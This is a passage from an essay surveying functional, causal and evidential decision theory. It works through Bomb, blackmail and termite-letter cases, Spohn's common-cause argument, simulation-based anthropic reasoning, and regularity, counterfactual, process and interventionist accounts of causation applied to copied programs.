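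It also suits software better than people. A programmer who wants a table of squares starts with the squaring function and writes code to compute it, so the function is part of the machine's history through the programmer's thoughts. Nobody built the human brain to compute a decision function. Evolution altered brains gradually as their surroundings changed, and any function we now ascribe to one is a description we fitted to it afterwards. A brain may still compute a function, but it's much less natural to say that the function came first.

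Yudkowsky and Soares can also reply that they take no position on what functions are. They explain in a footnote that they describe agents as implementing a logical object only to simplify the exposition, and that one could instead just say that the agents depend on each other. Someone who thinks abstract objects do not exist can therefore accept FDT.

By staying neutral, Yudkowsky and Soares avoid a commitment to abstract objects, but they still have to explain what the dependence consists in. Without the function, their account is left with two agents in sealed rooms whose choices depend on each other directly, which sounds more like a link between minds than the original account did.

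Their account of hypotheticals, the pictures an agent forms of how the world might look if she took each act, allows a more radical reply. They regard hypotheticals as tools that the agent builds from her beliefs, and deny that these have to be possible worlds that exist independently of her mind. They compare them to notes on scratch paper, which are "transient, useful, and possibly quite representationally thin". On this reading, an arrow from a function to a body is part of a method of calculation. Just as a bookkeeper can enter a debt as a negative number without believing that negative coins exist, an agent can draw the arrow without believing that functions move bodies.

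This answers the complaint about direction, but Yudkowsky and Soares cannot rely on it everywhere. They also call the hypotheticals of CDT and EDT "malformed", and say that their own agent's reasoning tracks "the real-world dependence relations that she believes exist". Scratch notes can be more or less useful, but they are malformed only if there is something they ought to match. If they only have to match the correlations in the world, EDT's hypotheticals do that too, and FDT no longer has a reason to ignore the lesion. If they have to match a further relation of dependence, critics can ask again what that relation is.

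Or perhaps the notes only have to be useful. FDT would then need no metaphysics, and its defenders could argue for it by showing how well agents do when they reason this way. This is most of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, but critics have found situations in which the agent seems to do terribly.

### A bomb in an open box

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill describes a case he calls Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100.

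A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of you to see which box you would take. She put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, and nothing there if it took Left. Her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted you would take Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe and have a happy life ahead of you. You will never meet another agent, and no one will have predicted any of your later choices.

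CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends Left. If your algorithm yielded "Left", it would also have done so in the simulation, the predictor would not have placed the bomb, and you would have saved $100.

If your function yields "Left", you burn to death only if the prediction was mistaken, which has a probability of about 1 in 10²⁴. If it yields "Right", you almost certainly pay $100. Left therefore has the higher expected value unless burning to death is as bad for you as losing about $10²⁶. But you have read the note and can see the bomb, so you already know that this is the 1-in-10²⁴ case.

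MacAskill argues that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: when an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each act will yield, she should take the act that yields the most. One might object that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact. MacAskill replies that an agent is certain of whatever is part of her evidence, and that his argument would also work with a similar principle for near-certainty.

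Schwarz makes the same complaint about blackmail. You have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and you are certain you will never be in a similar situation again. Under FDT you should refuse, because if you were the kind of person who refuses, you would probably not have been blackmailed. Schwarz asks how that is relevant, since "not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

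Schwarz also points out that FDT's recommendation to refuse blackmail can't rest simply on what would happen if you refused. If you were to refuse a blackmailer, there would have to be a blackmailer to refuse, but FDT recommends refusing because of scenarios in which nobody blackmails you. He therefore advises Yudkowsky and Soares to drop their claims about what would happen if the agent performed an act, and to speak only of what would happen if FDT had a certain output.

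FDT's graphs show this feature. *Operationalizing FDT* notes that an agent who follows CDT can never have observed anything downstream of her act, because everything downstream lies in her future. In FDT's graph of Bomb, the agent intervenes on the function node. An arrow runs from that node to the simulation, and the bomb and the note, which she has already seen, lie further along the same path.

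This problem can arise without a predictor. In Schwarz's Procreation case, you know that having children would make your life miserable, and you have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, there is a significant probability that you wouldn't exist. You would rather exist miserably than not at all, so FDT recommends having them. But you already exist, and your decision can't change that. In Bomb, someone suffers only after an astronomically rare mistake, whereas in Procreation every generation that follows FDT is miserable even though nobody makes a mistake.

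The blogger Bentham's Bulldog adds an example in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. Everyone in the world has been put into a deep sleep. A predictor wakes you only if a simulation indicates that, thirty years later, you will painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. Her simulations are 99.9% accurate, and being awake is very good for you. FDT implies that you should cut off your leg when the thirty years are up, even though you have already been awake all that time.

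### The defenders' answer to Bomb

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their paper before MacAskill published Bomb, but they accept the same kind of consequence in a blackmail case. A blackmailer threatens to do $1,000,000 of damage unless the agent pays her $1,000. She makes the threat if she predicts that the agent will pay, and 0.09% of the time she wrongly predicts this of someone who will refuse. An agent whose function yields "pay" always faces the threat and loses $1,000, while one whose function yields "refuse" loses $1,000,000 in 0.09% of cases, or $900 on average. So an agent who follows FDT refuses, even after she has received the threat and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. If the error rate were above 0.1%, she would pay.

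They defend this by saying that an agent should choose from a "global perspective". She should ask what the entire universe would look like if the FDT algorithm behaved differently, rather than consider only the situation she is in. In Bomb, this means judging the choice across all the places where the function might run. Imagine a trillion trillion agents who face MacAskill's predictor. If all are disposed to take Left even when they see a bomb, about one burns and the rest pay nothing, whereas if all are disposed to take Right, nearly every one pays $100. On this view, the agent who finds the bomb has followed a good rule and been extraordinarily unlucky.

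The details of MacAskill's Bomb case make this answer uncomfortable. The case involves only one person, and nobody alive gains anything if she burns. The savings go to people who might have existed or to versions of her own life that she knows did not happen. Bentham's Bulldog objects that decision theory is about which act is rational when the agent acts, and that a disposition can be good to have even though it sometimes leads to an irrational act. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this distinction between good dispositions and rational acts because they think a rational agent should act as she would have committed herself to act beforehand.

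Some defenders say instead that you can't tell whether you are the real agent or the predictor's simulation, much as Neal argues about Newcomb's problem. If you are the simulation, taking Left keeps the bomb out of the box. Bentham's Bulldog answers that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, in which case you know you aren't the simulation. And a selfish simulation would have no reason to care what happens to the real agent. Even if the defenders' reply works, it doesn't support the thesis that choices can depend on each other without causation, because a simulation whose output leads the predictor to leave out the bomb causally affects the box.

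Schwarz thinks neither side can win this argument by citing cases. He says you would be insane not to pay the blackmailer, Yudkowsky and Soares say you would be irrational to pay, and neither side can prove its claim from premises the other accepts. He adds that who does better depends on how you measure success. Among people who have already received the threat, those who follow CDT do much better, but people known to follow FDT receive fewer threats.

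The agent who takes Left has no false beliefs about physics. She knows that the bomb is there and that she is about to burn, and she doesn't think her choice can make the bomb vanish or change the past. Critics can more fairly object that she lets outcomes she knows are no longer possible outweigh the one she is about to suffer. Appealing to the global perspective doesn't answer this objection, because taking that perspective means giving those outcomes weight.

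However, the accusation concerns how FDT treats observations, not whether two agents can depend on a shared function. One could keep the function node and change the rule so that the agent first holds fixed what she has seen. In Bomb she would then hold the bomb fixed and pay the $100. In the twin case she would still cooperate, because she has seen nothing of the other room to hold fixed. An agent who follows EDT already makes both choices, without a function node.

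## Two views that do without logical influence

An agent who follows EDT cooperates with her twin and avoids the bomb without using a function node, so perhaps nobody needs one. Some philosophers look instead for an ordinary physical cause that the usual descriptions of the twins and the predictor leave out. Others think good evidence about what someone else will do is enough to act on, whether or not the agent can influence that person's choice.

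### Deciding before the predictor predicts

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that causal decision theorists should take one box. He had been a two-boxer since 1976 and still counts himself a causal decision theorist. His argument depends on distinguishing an act, such as reaching for a box, from the decision behind it. The decision is a state of the agent's mind, made up of her beliefs, her desires and the intention they produce, and it exists before she acts. Spohn includes this state in his causal graph, though decision theorists usually leave it out because a graph is meant to show what the agent is deciding about.

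One arrow then runs from the decision to the act. Spohn suggests that another runs from the decision to the prediction, which makes the decision a common cause of both. If deciding to take one box leads the predictor to put in the million, any causal decision theorist can agree that one should decide to take one box. Someone who leaves the decision out of the graph still has to show that the act and the prediction are correlated, and can do so with an arrow from the act to the prediction. Spohn calls this a "shadow arrow". It only stands in for the missing common cause, although it looks like backward causation.

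Spohn thinks this is easier to see in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow at noon. The toxin will make you feel awful for a few hours. She checks your intention with a brain scanner and pays whether or not you drink. By noon you will have no reason to drink, so it seems you can't honestly intend to. Spohn answers that having decided includes refusing to reconsider. A decision made before midnight causes both the scanner's reading and tomorrow's drinking. Since $10,000 is worth a few bad hours, you should decide to drink and then do it without further thought.

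Spohn does not think agents should act on every correlation. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, he would smoke, because his decisions do not affect the gene. But if the desire itself caused cancer other than through smoking, he thinks a rational person would neither want to smoke nor do so.

This is hard to apply to Newcomb's problem because the agent may first hear about the boxes when she is standing in front of them, long after the prediction. Spohn replies that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along, simply by being rational, and that the predictor noticed how consistently rational she was. He compares this to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which people hold without ever having considered it. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. Neal's objection that people reconsider their views applies here. Spohn can say that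 anyone who would reconsider had never really decided, but then the agent in front of the boxes is finding out what she decided long ago. If she finds that she was committed to two-boxing, Spohn has no advice that can still help her.

Spohn's predictor can simulate the agent, watch her habits or scan her brain, as long as the decision itself leaves a trace that the predictor can detect. Reading the agent's DNA at birth is different, because her genes influence her decision but carry no trace of it. The philosopher Ellery Eells had earlier drawn a graph like this, in which an unknown factor causes both the prediction and the decision. He argued that an agent who knows her own state of mind learns nothing more about that factor from her act, so she should take both boxes. Spohn agrees about that graph, and one-boxes only because he thinks the decision itself is the common cause.

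The twins raise the same problem. Suppose an engineer copies the program on Monday and the two copies choose on Friday. If the program was already committed to cooperating on Monday, both copies inherit the commitment, and it causes both acts. If each copy decides only on Friday, the two decisions are separate and neither causes the other, so Spohn's reason for cooperating no longer applies. Twins with no shared history, like the human and alien calculators, have no earlier decision to inherit. Spohn accepts the principle that if two things correlate and neither causes the other, they have a common cause. He would therefore have to find a common cause for these twins' choices or give up the principle.

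*Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also supports one-boxing, but does so by adding non-causal knowledge to the causal graph. This may be more intuitive, but it loses the main attraction of Spohn's account, that every arrow in his full graph is an ordinary causal one.

### Perhaps the agent is the prediction

Neal's argument from simulation relies on a different physical cause, the choice made by a simulation of the agent. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the calculation. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent, and she thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real person. Both versions care only about the real person's money. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in $1,000,000. If she is real, it costs her $1,000. One-boxing is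 therefore better on average by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000, or $499,500. It remains better as long as the probability that she is the simulation is above 1 in 1,001.

Cooper and colleagues imagine that a predictor who is right only 75% of the time tosses a coin. On heads, the predictor fills the box at random. On tails, she runs a simulation and fills the box if the simulated agent takes one box. The agent then has to work out how likely she is to be a simulation, and philosophers disagree about how to do this. "Halfers" say that she would face the boxes however the coin landed, so facing them gives her no evidence about how it landed, and the probability that she is a simulation is one in four. "Thirders" count one agent on heads and two on tails, so they consider tails twice as likely as heads and put the probability at one in three. The agent takes one box on either view.

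A predictor who reads genes, or who looks at how similar people have chosen, doesn't run a simulation that the agent could be. Cooper and colleagues suggest that perhaps the agent should identify with the prediction anyway, because anything that is sure to act as she does might count as an exact copy for this purpose. *Decision Theory but also Ghosts*, a forum essay, goes further and describes subjunctive dependence as "just regular causality but with ghosts". The essay defines a ghost as something that has experiences without being physically real, and includes characters in stories and the people we imagine when we predict what others will do. On this view, even a crude prediction of you might contain a ghost who is sure that she is real, so your being sure that you are real is no evidence that you are.

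Readers of the essay objected that a pocket calculator contains no ghosts, and that the author had assumed ghosts have experiences. The author replied that a ghost only needs to believe it has them. But a predictor's note that reads "one box" does not believe anything. If the only reason to identify with the note is that it always matches what the agent does, the argument no longer relies on ordinary causation and is close to FDT. Cooper and colleagues point out that the two would still differ, because in the simulation argument the agent settles either her own act or the prediction, depending on which she is, whereas in FDT she settles both at once.

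The twin case is harder still. Cooper and colleagues call their twins Dorothea and Theodora. Dorothea supposes that she may be a simulation in Theodora's head that determines what Theodora will do. In the simple case where Theodora always matches her, Dorothea assigns a probability of one half to being the simulation. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating gains her $1,000,000 if she is the simulation and costs her $1,000 if she is not, so she cooperates.

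The method also works for some twins who match imperfectly. In one example, Theodora chooses twice, with no memory of the first occasion. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates each time with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Theodora would behave the same way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, then copied the majority's choice with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. There would then be six simulations and one real Dorothea, so Dorothea assigns probability 6/7 to being simulated. But the method works only if Theodora's behaviour varies continuously with Dorothea's. Cooper and colleagues show that when it jumps, there are cases in which no reasonable way of assigning these probabilities would always let CDT agree with the policy that is best in advance.

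These simulations only redescribe a correlation, since nobody in the story runs them, and they help only if every simulated Dorothea wants the real Dorothea to be rich. In the original problem, each twin wants money for herself. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose essay on controlling the past is the subject of Soares's notes, makes this one of his main objections. Suppose Newcomb's predictor will switch the simulation off as soon as the simulation chooses, and the simulation doesn't care what happens afterwards. An agent who thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real person, and who is 99% sure that both will two-box, expects $5,000 from one-boxing and $5,500 from two-boxing. A selfish twin who doesn't know which room she is in reasons similarly and defects. If the twins wear different hats, she knows which twin she is, so she lacks the uncertainty that the simulation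 argument needs.

The essay on ghosts replies that someone who can't tell which version of herself she is shouldn't be selfish towards the others. It recommends that she change herself so that all her versions work for their common benefit. This may be good advice, but it amounts to telling her to change what she wants, whereas the twin case is about what a selfish agent should do.

### Evidence without influence

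EDT has no difficulty with selfish twins, gene-readers or aliens. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write EDT and CDT so that they differ in a single term. Let A be an act, K the facts that the act does not causally influence, C the facts that it does, and u the value of the result. Each theory adds up the following over all the possible values of K and C:

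- **EDT:** P(K | A) × P(C | K, A) × u(K, C, A)
- **CDT:** P(K) × P(C | K, A) × u(K, C, A)

In the twin case, K is the button the twin presses. Isaacs and Levinstein add that FDT's formula looks like CDT's, except that K includes only facts that don't depend on the agent's decision procedure.

A simple argument supports EDT's version. Someone who wants to know how well she will do if she cooperates should consider only the situations in which she cooperates, and P(K | A) is the probability of K in those situations. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a set of course notes, connects this with an axiom of Richard Jeffrey's. The axiom says that the desirability of a proposition is the average of the desirabilities of the ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each is if the proposition is true. So the expected utility EDT gives an act is how desirable it is that the agent performs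 it. According to the notes, even causal decision theorists tend to accept the axiom. They then have to say that an agent should sometimes perform an act she would rather not learn she had performed.

Arif Ahmed, one of EDT's leading defenders, argues in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) that an agent should choose the act that is the best evidence for the outcomes she wants, and that her beliefs about causes should play no separate role. He defends the argument from wealth, which is that everyone, including causal decision theorists, can foresee that one-boxers will end up richer. He also argues against CDT using bets about the past, where it seems to recommend an option the agent can foresee will do worse.

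Carlsmith argues against CDT in terms of "control". He imagines an agent and a perfect copy of her, each with a whiteboard, so far apart that no signal could pass between them in time. When the agent writes a sentence on her board, the same sentence appears on the copy's. If somebody offered her ten million dollars to make the boards differ, she would fail, however hard she tried. Carlsmith concludes that she controls what her copy writes without causing it. He doesn't mean that she changes what it writes, as if the copy had been going to write one thing until she made it write another.

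He also argues that under CDT, an agent bases her decisions on amounts of money she has no reason to expect. Suppose an agent and her copy can each either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand, and she is 99% sure her copy will take the thousand. Under CDT, the expected value of sending the million is $10,000, because she has a 1% chance of receiving a million. But if she sends it, so does her copy, and she receives a million for certain.

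Causal decision theorists can accept all of this and still deny that she controls anything, unless causation should be understood in terms of what agents can bring about, as some philosophers propose. The whiteboard example also works equally well in the other direction, and Carlsmith acknowledges that each copy is controlled by the other as much as it controls the other.

He has a better way of distinguishing control from mere correlation, which is to imagine making the same choice many times. Suppose you could practise Newcomb's problem with play money as often as you liked. You might choose on impulse, count the letters in a sentence to decide, or change your mind at the last moment, and the opaque box would still be full exactly when you took it alone. After enough rounds you would feel that you could decide what was in it. Now suppose you were born a million times into a world where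 half the population has the smoking lesion, and you refrained from smoking every time. You should have the lesion in about half a million of those lives, but if the correlation held, you would never have it. So either the correlation breaks down when you experiment, or your choice controls whether you have the lesion and refraining isn't foolish.

This distinction does not require functions or simulations, but it applies most clearly to perfect copies and extremely detailed predictions. Carlsmith concedes that two people with slightly different minds might soon stop matching if they experimented like this. He replies that a correlation that holds only when real money is at stake is still the relevant one in those cases.

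### The lesion and the tickle

The usual objection to EDT is that its followers "manage the news", as Lewis put it, by avoiding acts that would be bad news even when avoiding them does no good. The smoking lesion is the standard example. Eells developed the tickle defence in reply. Suppose that 90% of those who crave cigarettes have the lesion, whether or not they give in to the craving. Someone who notices the craving should be 90% sure that she has the lesion. Lighting a cigarette doesn't change that probability, so EDT permits smoking.

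Ahmed discusses a more everyday case. You wake up with no working clock and wonder whether to run to work. Once you take into account that you don't know the time, running is no further evidence of how late you are, even though people who run to work are often late already. Many of those people run because they know the time.

The tickle defence works only if the agent can observe whatever influences her decision. If the lesion works through a preference she can't detect, her act is still evidence about whether she has the lesion, and EDT may still recommend refraining. Yudkowsky and Soares note that versions of EDT that recommend smoking because of the tickle defence can also recommend taking both of Newcomb's boxes. This can happen if the defence assumes too much self-knowledge, because an agent who knows exactly what she is about to decide already has all the evidence her act could give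 her about the prediction, or about her twin. An evidentialist who wants to smoke and also to cooperate can say that the lesion acts through a craving she notices before she starts deliberating, whereas her twin matches the outcome of her deliberation, which she doesn't yet know. This is reasonable for a lesion that works through cravings, but it doesn't cover one that affects deliberation directly.

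Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a choice between $1 and $100 in which an agent who follows EDT can get stuck in a bad habit. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, in which case she will need a $1,000 hospital check-up. Suppose she believes that she almost always takes the $1. Then taking the $100 would be strong evidence that a cosmic ray has hit her, so she takes the $1, and her belief stays true. An evidentialist can fairly ask why a sensible agent would ever have started with that belief, but an agent who has it will keep taking the $1 as long as she follows EDT.

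### A letter about termites

The termite letter is a more serious problem for EDT. It is known as XOR blackmail, after the logician's term for "exactly one of the two", because it comes only if the house has termites or the agent would pay, but not both. Suppose that one house in a hundred has termites. Before any letter arrives, the possibilities are:

| | Termites (1 in 100) | Clean house (99 in 100) |
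|---|---|---|
| **Agent who would pay** | no letter, loses $1,000,000 | letter, loses $1,000 |
| **Agent who would refuse** | letter, loses $1,000,000 | no letter, loses nothing |

The agent who would pay loses an average of $10,990 (0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000), while the agent who would refuse loses $10,000. Both have termites equally often, and paying changes only which cases bring a letter. Yet an agent who follows EDT pays, because she reasons from the fact that she has received the letter. A predictor who knows this can send her letters in 99 cases out of 100 and collect $1,000 each time.

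The tickle defence doesn't help her here, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that ratification doesn't either. Ratification requires that an act still look best to an agent who is sure she will choose it, and paying still looks best to her when she is sure she will pay. Carlsmith finds the case close to decisive against EDT. He contrasts it with one in which a predictor writes to everyone once a year and infests the houses of those she expects to refuse. An agent who follows CDT ignores these letters and gets termites every year, while one who follows EDT pays and stays free of them. Paying seems much more sensible in this case, because the predictor's forecast now determines who gets termites and not just who gets a letter.

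An evidentialist can answer XOR blackmail in several ways. She can accept the verdict and say that, once the letter has come, the people who pay are the ones with clean houses. This is consistent, but it makes the argument from wealth depend on whom we count, because EDT does best among people who have received the letter but worse across the whole population. She can also commit herself to refusing before any letter arrives, when EDT itself favours refusing by $990. But if she has not committed by the time the letter comes, she still pays.

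Treutlein (2017) suggests another answer in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*. If the predictor predicts the agent by simulating her, then an agent reading the letter doesn't know whether she is real or simulated. Treutlein thinks this uncertainty makes decision theories more impartial, as though the agent didn't yet know her position in the story. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, an essay by a reader of Ahmed's book, finds that the same uncertainty helps EDT when the agent can see into both boxes.

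Whether it helps with the termites depends on how the agent reasons about simulations. The simulation reads the letter in every case, and the real agent reads it only when the predictor sends it. A halfer therefore learns nothing from reading it, since some version of her was bound to. Her probability of termites stays at 1% whether she pays or refuses, so she refuses. A thirder weights each case by its number of readers. If she pays, the infested case has one reader and the clean case has two, so the probability of termites is 0.01 / (0.01 + 2 × 0.99), or about 0.5%. If she refuses, the numbers of readers are reversed and the probability is about 2%. Paying is still good news for her, worth far more than $1,000, so she pays.

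So EDT needs the halfer's view here, while the simulation argument for CDT works better with the thirder's. According to Cooper and colleagues, thirding guarantees that CDT can agree with the policy that is best in advance when all the dependence comes from exact copies.

The answer to a case with no predictor depends on the same dispute. Levinstein, who had earlier defended FDT with Soares, and his co-author Isaacs imagine a prisoner called John, whose captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, he sees a light that is 90% likely to be red if the coin landed tails and 90% likely to be green if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red too. The captors erase his memory after the first round, and he knows that he will always make the same choice on seeing red. He now sees a red light.

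If John doesn't pay, he should be 90% sure that he will be tortured. If he does pay, he may have seen red in both rounds, in which case the second light adds no evidence and the probability is still 90%. Or he may have seen green and then red, in which case the evidence from the two lights cancels out and the probability is 50%. He doesn't know which, so his probability falls between the two. Under EDT, he should therefore pay if he cares enough about avoiding torture, even though paying only weakens his evidence. Under CDT and FDT, he should keep the dollar.

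Isaacs and Levinstein admit that their argument fails if John reasons as strict halfers do. He then learns only that he sees red at least once, which has a probability of 99% on tails and 19% on heads whether he pays or not. The probability of torture is about 84% either way, so paying wouldn't even be good news. But this reasoning has a strange consequence. Suppose the captors replace each green light with green, green, red, and each red light with green, red, red. John is then certain to see both colours at some point, so a strict halfer would say that the colour he sees now is no evidence about the coin. EDT can avoid recommending payment in both cases, but only when combined with a view of evidence that many people will find harder to believe than FDT.

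Ahmed rejects the comparison of evidentialists to ostriches. According to Isaacs and Levinstein, he thinks it fits only a theory that recommends changing one's beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem fantastic. They agree that EDT does not recommend this, but reply that John is still paying to avoid bad news and gets nothing else for his money.

### What each view concedes

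Spohn and the defenders of the simulation argument accept the critics' main principle, that an agent can influence only what some physical process connects her to. They also accept its consequences when they can't find such a process. Spohn can give a selfish agent no reason to cooperate with a twin who shares none of her history, and the simulation argument fails for selfish twins in general. But they agree with FDT's defenders that an agent should consider what her act depends on, as well as the act itself. Spohn's graph of Newcomb's problem has the same shape as FDT's, with arrows running from a common source to the act and to the prediction. In his graph, though, that source is a state of the agent's brain at a particular time, so he never has to suppose that a function has a different output.

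Evidentialists can concede even more to the critics by agreeing that the agent has no influence of any kind on her twin, and that her twin might still have cooperated if she had defected. They side with the defenders only on what she should do, and they can do so whenever her choice is good evidence about her twin's, even if the twin is an alien one. But without a notion of influence, they have trouble explaining why a decision should take account of a twin's choice but not the news in a termite letter. FDT's defenders introduced the function to draw that distinction.

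Carlsmith accepts the defenders' claim that an agent can control things she does not cause, but he doesn't adopt their theory. He leans slightly toward EDT over CDT in principle, though he suspects that people who tried to follow EDT would do silly things. He is also drawn to the idea that an agent should follow whatever policy she would have wanted to commit to beforehand. That policy depends on how much of her present knowledge she imagines not having, and he doesn't know how anyone should choose the amount.

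## What makes a connection causal

Leslie, Carlsmith and the defenders of FDT agree with Lewis that the agent does not cause her twin to cooperate. They might all be wrong, because philosophers have no agreed definition of causation. If a good definition turned out to count the agent's choice as a cause of her twin's, an agent who follows CDT could cooperate too, and nobody would need a second, non-causal kind of dependence to explain why she should.

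The main accounts are easiest to compare on a single case. On Monday an engineer writes a deterministic program, copies the source file onto two machines, and seals them in separate rooms. On Friday both machines receive the same input and both press "cooperate". The source file clearly helped to cause both presses. It is less clear whether one press causes the other, or whether the mathematical fact that the program's function yields "cooperate" on that input causes either of them.

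### Regular patterns

David Hume defined a cause as an object followed by another, where all objects similar to the first are followed by objects similar to the second. He also required cause and effect to be adjacent, or linked by a chain of adjacent events. Regularity accounts of causation descend from this definition.

The twins' presses are perfectly correlated, since neither copy ever cooperates on an input without the other. If they press at the same instant, neither press comes first, so neither is the cause. But if the engineer delays the second machine's input by a minute, the second press always follows the first, and on a simple regularity account the first causes the second. Hume could still object that no chain of events joins the two rooms.

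Few philosophers would conclude that the first twin causes the second to press. J. L. Mackie used a similar case to show what is wrong with simple regularity accounts. Every working day, factory hooters sound in Manchester at five o'clock, and shortly afterwards workers in London go home. The Londoners would go home even if somebody silenced the hooters. The clock explains both events, as the source file explains both presses.

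### One small miracle

Lewis based his account of causation on counterfactuals. An event depends causally on an earlier one if it would not have happened without the earlier one, and chains of such dependence link causes to their effects. The account therefore needs a rule for imagining that something did not happen.

Lewis's rule ranks imagined worlds by how similar they are to ours. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains, the rule gives the most weight to avoiding large, widespread violations of the laws of nature, then to matching the actual facts exactly over as much of space and time as possible, and less to avoiding small, local violations. In a deterministic world, the most similar world in which an event doesn't happen is usually one that matches ours until just beforehand, when a small "miracle" prevents the event.

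Suppose the agent's machine had pressed "defect". A stray voltage in her room on Friday is enough to make this true, and her twin still cooperates. To make the twin defect as well, we would have to add a second miracle in the other room, or imagine that something corrupted the source file on Monday before the engineer copied it. The second miracle makes the imagined world less like ours for no gain, and the corrupted file makes it differ from ours four days earlier. On Lewis's ranking, the world with the single late miracle is closest to ours, so neither press causes the other.

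The rule excludes reasoning from an effect back to its cause, which philosophers call backtracking. An example is reasoning that if the agent had defected, the file must have been different, and so her twin would have defected too. Without this exclusion, the rule would wrongly count some effects as causes. For example, a falling barometer comes before a storm because low air pressure produces both. If we could reason that without the fall there would have been no low pressure, and so no storm, the rule would count the barometer's fall as a cause of the storm.

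Lewis also required causes and effects to be distinct events. If a woman had not said "hello", she would not have said "hello" loudly, but her saying it did not cause her to say it loudly, because these are not two separate events. The twins' presses meet this requirement because they happen in different rooms.

The fact that the function yields "cooperate" on Friday's input is not an event, since it does not happen at any time or place. One could define a scattered event made up of every run of the program on Friday that yields "cooperate", but both presses would then be parts of it, and a whole does not cause its own parts. Defenders of FDT can accept this. A whole and its parts depend on each other in some sense, so Lewis's requirement that cause and effect be distinct events leaves room for dependence that isn't causal.

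### Something that travels

On the process accounts of Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe, a cause must be connected to its effect by a physical process that runs continuously through space and time and carries energy, momentum or some other conserved quantity. Such a process runs from the engineer's keyboard to each machine. None runs between the machines on Friday, and a mathematical function has no energy to transfer. So the source file causes both presses, but the function doesn't cause either one, and neither twin causes the other's press.

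Critics who object that no physical process links the twins seem to have a process account of causation in mind. But process accounts exclude much of what most people call causation. If a gardener doesn't water a plant and it dies, most people would say her failure to water it caused its death, though no energy passed from her inaction to the plant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the example of gravity. If a Newtonian theory in which bodies attract each other directly across empty space had been right, a process account would deny that this attraction was causation. Yet moving one body would still have moved the other, which seems to be what matters to anyone who wants to move the second body.

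The lack of a process between the rooms is therefore weaker evidence than critics think. A better test is whether changing one twin's act would change the other's.

### Changing one thing and leaving the rest alone

Interventionist accounts make this test precise. The computer scientist Judea Pearl represents a causal system as a set of equations, one for each variable, in which every equation stands for a separate mechanism that someone could disrupt without disturbing the others. Let S be the move that the source file prescribes for Friday's input, A the agent's act and B her twin's. If the machines work properly, there are two equations:

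- A = S
- B = S

In Pearl's framework, an intervention on A replaces its equation with a value, such as A = defect. The equation for B doesn't change, so B is still whatever the file prescribes. Damaging the agent's machine is an intervention of this kind, so it doesn't affect her twin. An intervention on S sets S = defect and keeps the equations for A and B, so both acts change. Editing the file before the engineer copies it therefore changes both machines.

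As with the smokers, a forced act does not provide the evidence that an observed one does. An onlooker who sees the agent cooperate can infer that the agent's twin will too, but if a technician forces the agent's machine to cooperate, the onlooker learns nothing about the file. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) uses Pearl-style interventions to formalise CDT.

The philosopher James Woodward defines an intervention more carefully, always in relation to a possible effect. For a technician's interference to count as an intervention on the agent's act with respect to her twin's, four things have to be true:

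1. The interference alone determines the agent's act, so her program no longer has any say.
2. The interference does not affect the twin by any route that bypasses the agent's act.
3. Nothing that causes the interference affects the twin by such a route either. The technician must not decide what to do by reading the source file, for example.
4. The interference leaves every other cause of the twin's act as it was.

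The second condition rules out editing the source file to test whether the agent's act influences her twin's. Both machines might defect after the edit, but the edit reaches the twin directly, not through the agent's act. Similarly, if patients given a useless drug recover because of the placebo effect, researchers would be wrong to credit the drug. When the technician meets all four conditions, the twin's act doesn't change, so on Woodward's account the agent's act does not cause it.

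An agent's own decision is not an intervention in this sense. It comes from her program, which violates the first condition, and the program's source also shaped her twin, which violates the third. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a similar point about free acts in general. An experimenter can freely choose to set a barometer's needle to match the air pressure, and the needle will then still predict storms.

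This gives opponents of CDT a reasonable complaint. An agent who follows the graphical version of the theory evaluates her options as if a technician were about to override her program, even though she knows that none will. But the complaint is about how she should choose, and it doesn't change whether the connection is causal. For interventionists, that depends only on what would happen if somebody intervened, whether or not anybody does.

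### Can anyone intervene on a function?

It is harder to say whether the function causes the two acts. We can write the equations as A = F and B = F, where F is the function's output on Friday's input. On paper, replacing F's value with "defect" changes both acts, exactly as with S. If causation required only this, the function would cause both acts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes two ways of understanding an intervention. On the permissive reading, an intervention sets a variable to a new value in the equations, no matter how the change might come about. On the stricter reading, the change must be possible in some sense, though not necessarily physically possible. Perhaps no process could alter the moon's pull on the sea without also disturbing the tides in some other way, but physicists can describe the change coherently and calculate what would follow. Woodward thinks this is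 enough to make the moon's pull a cause of the tides.

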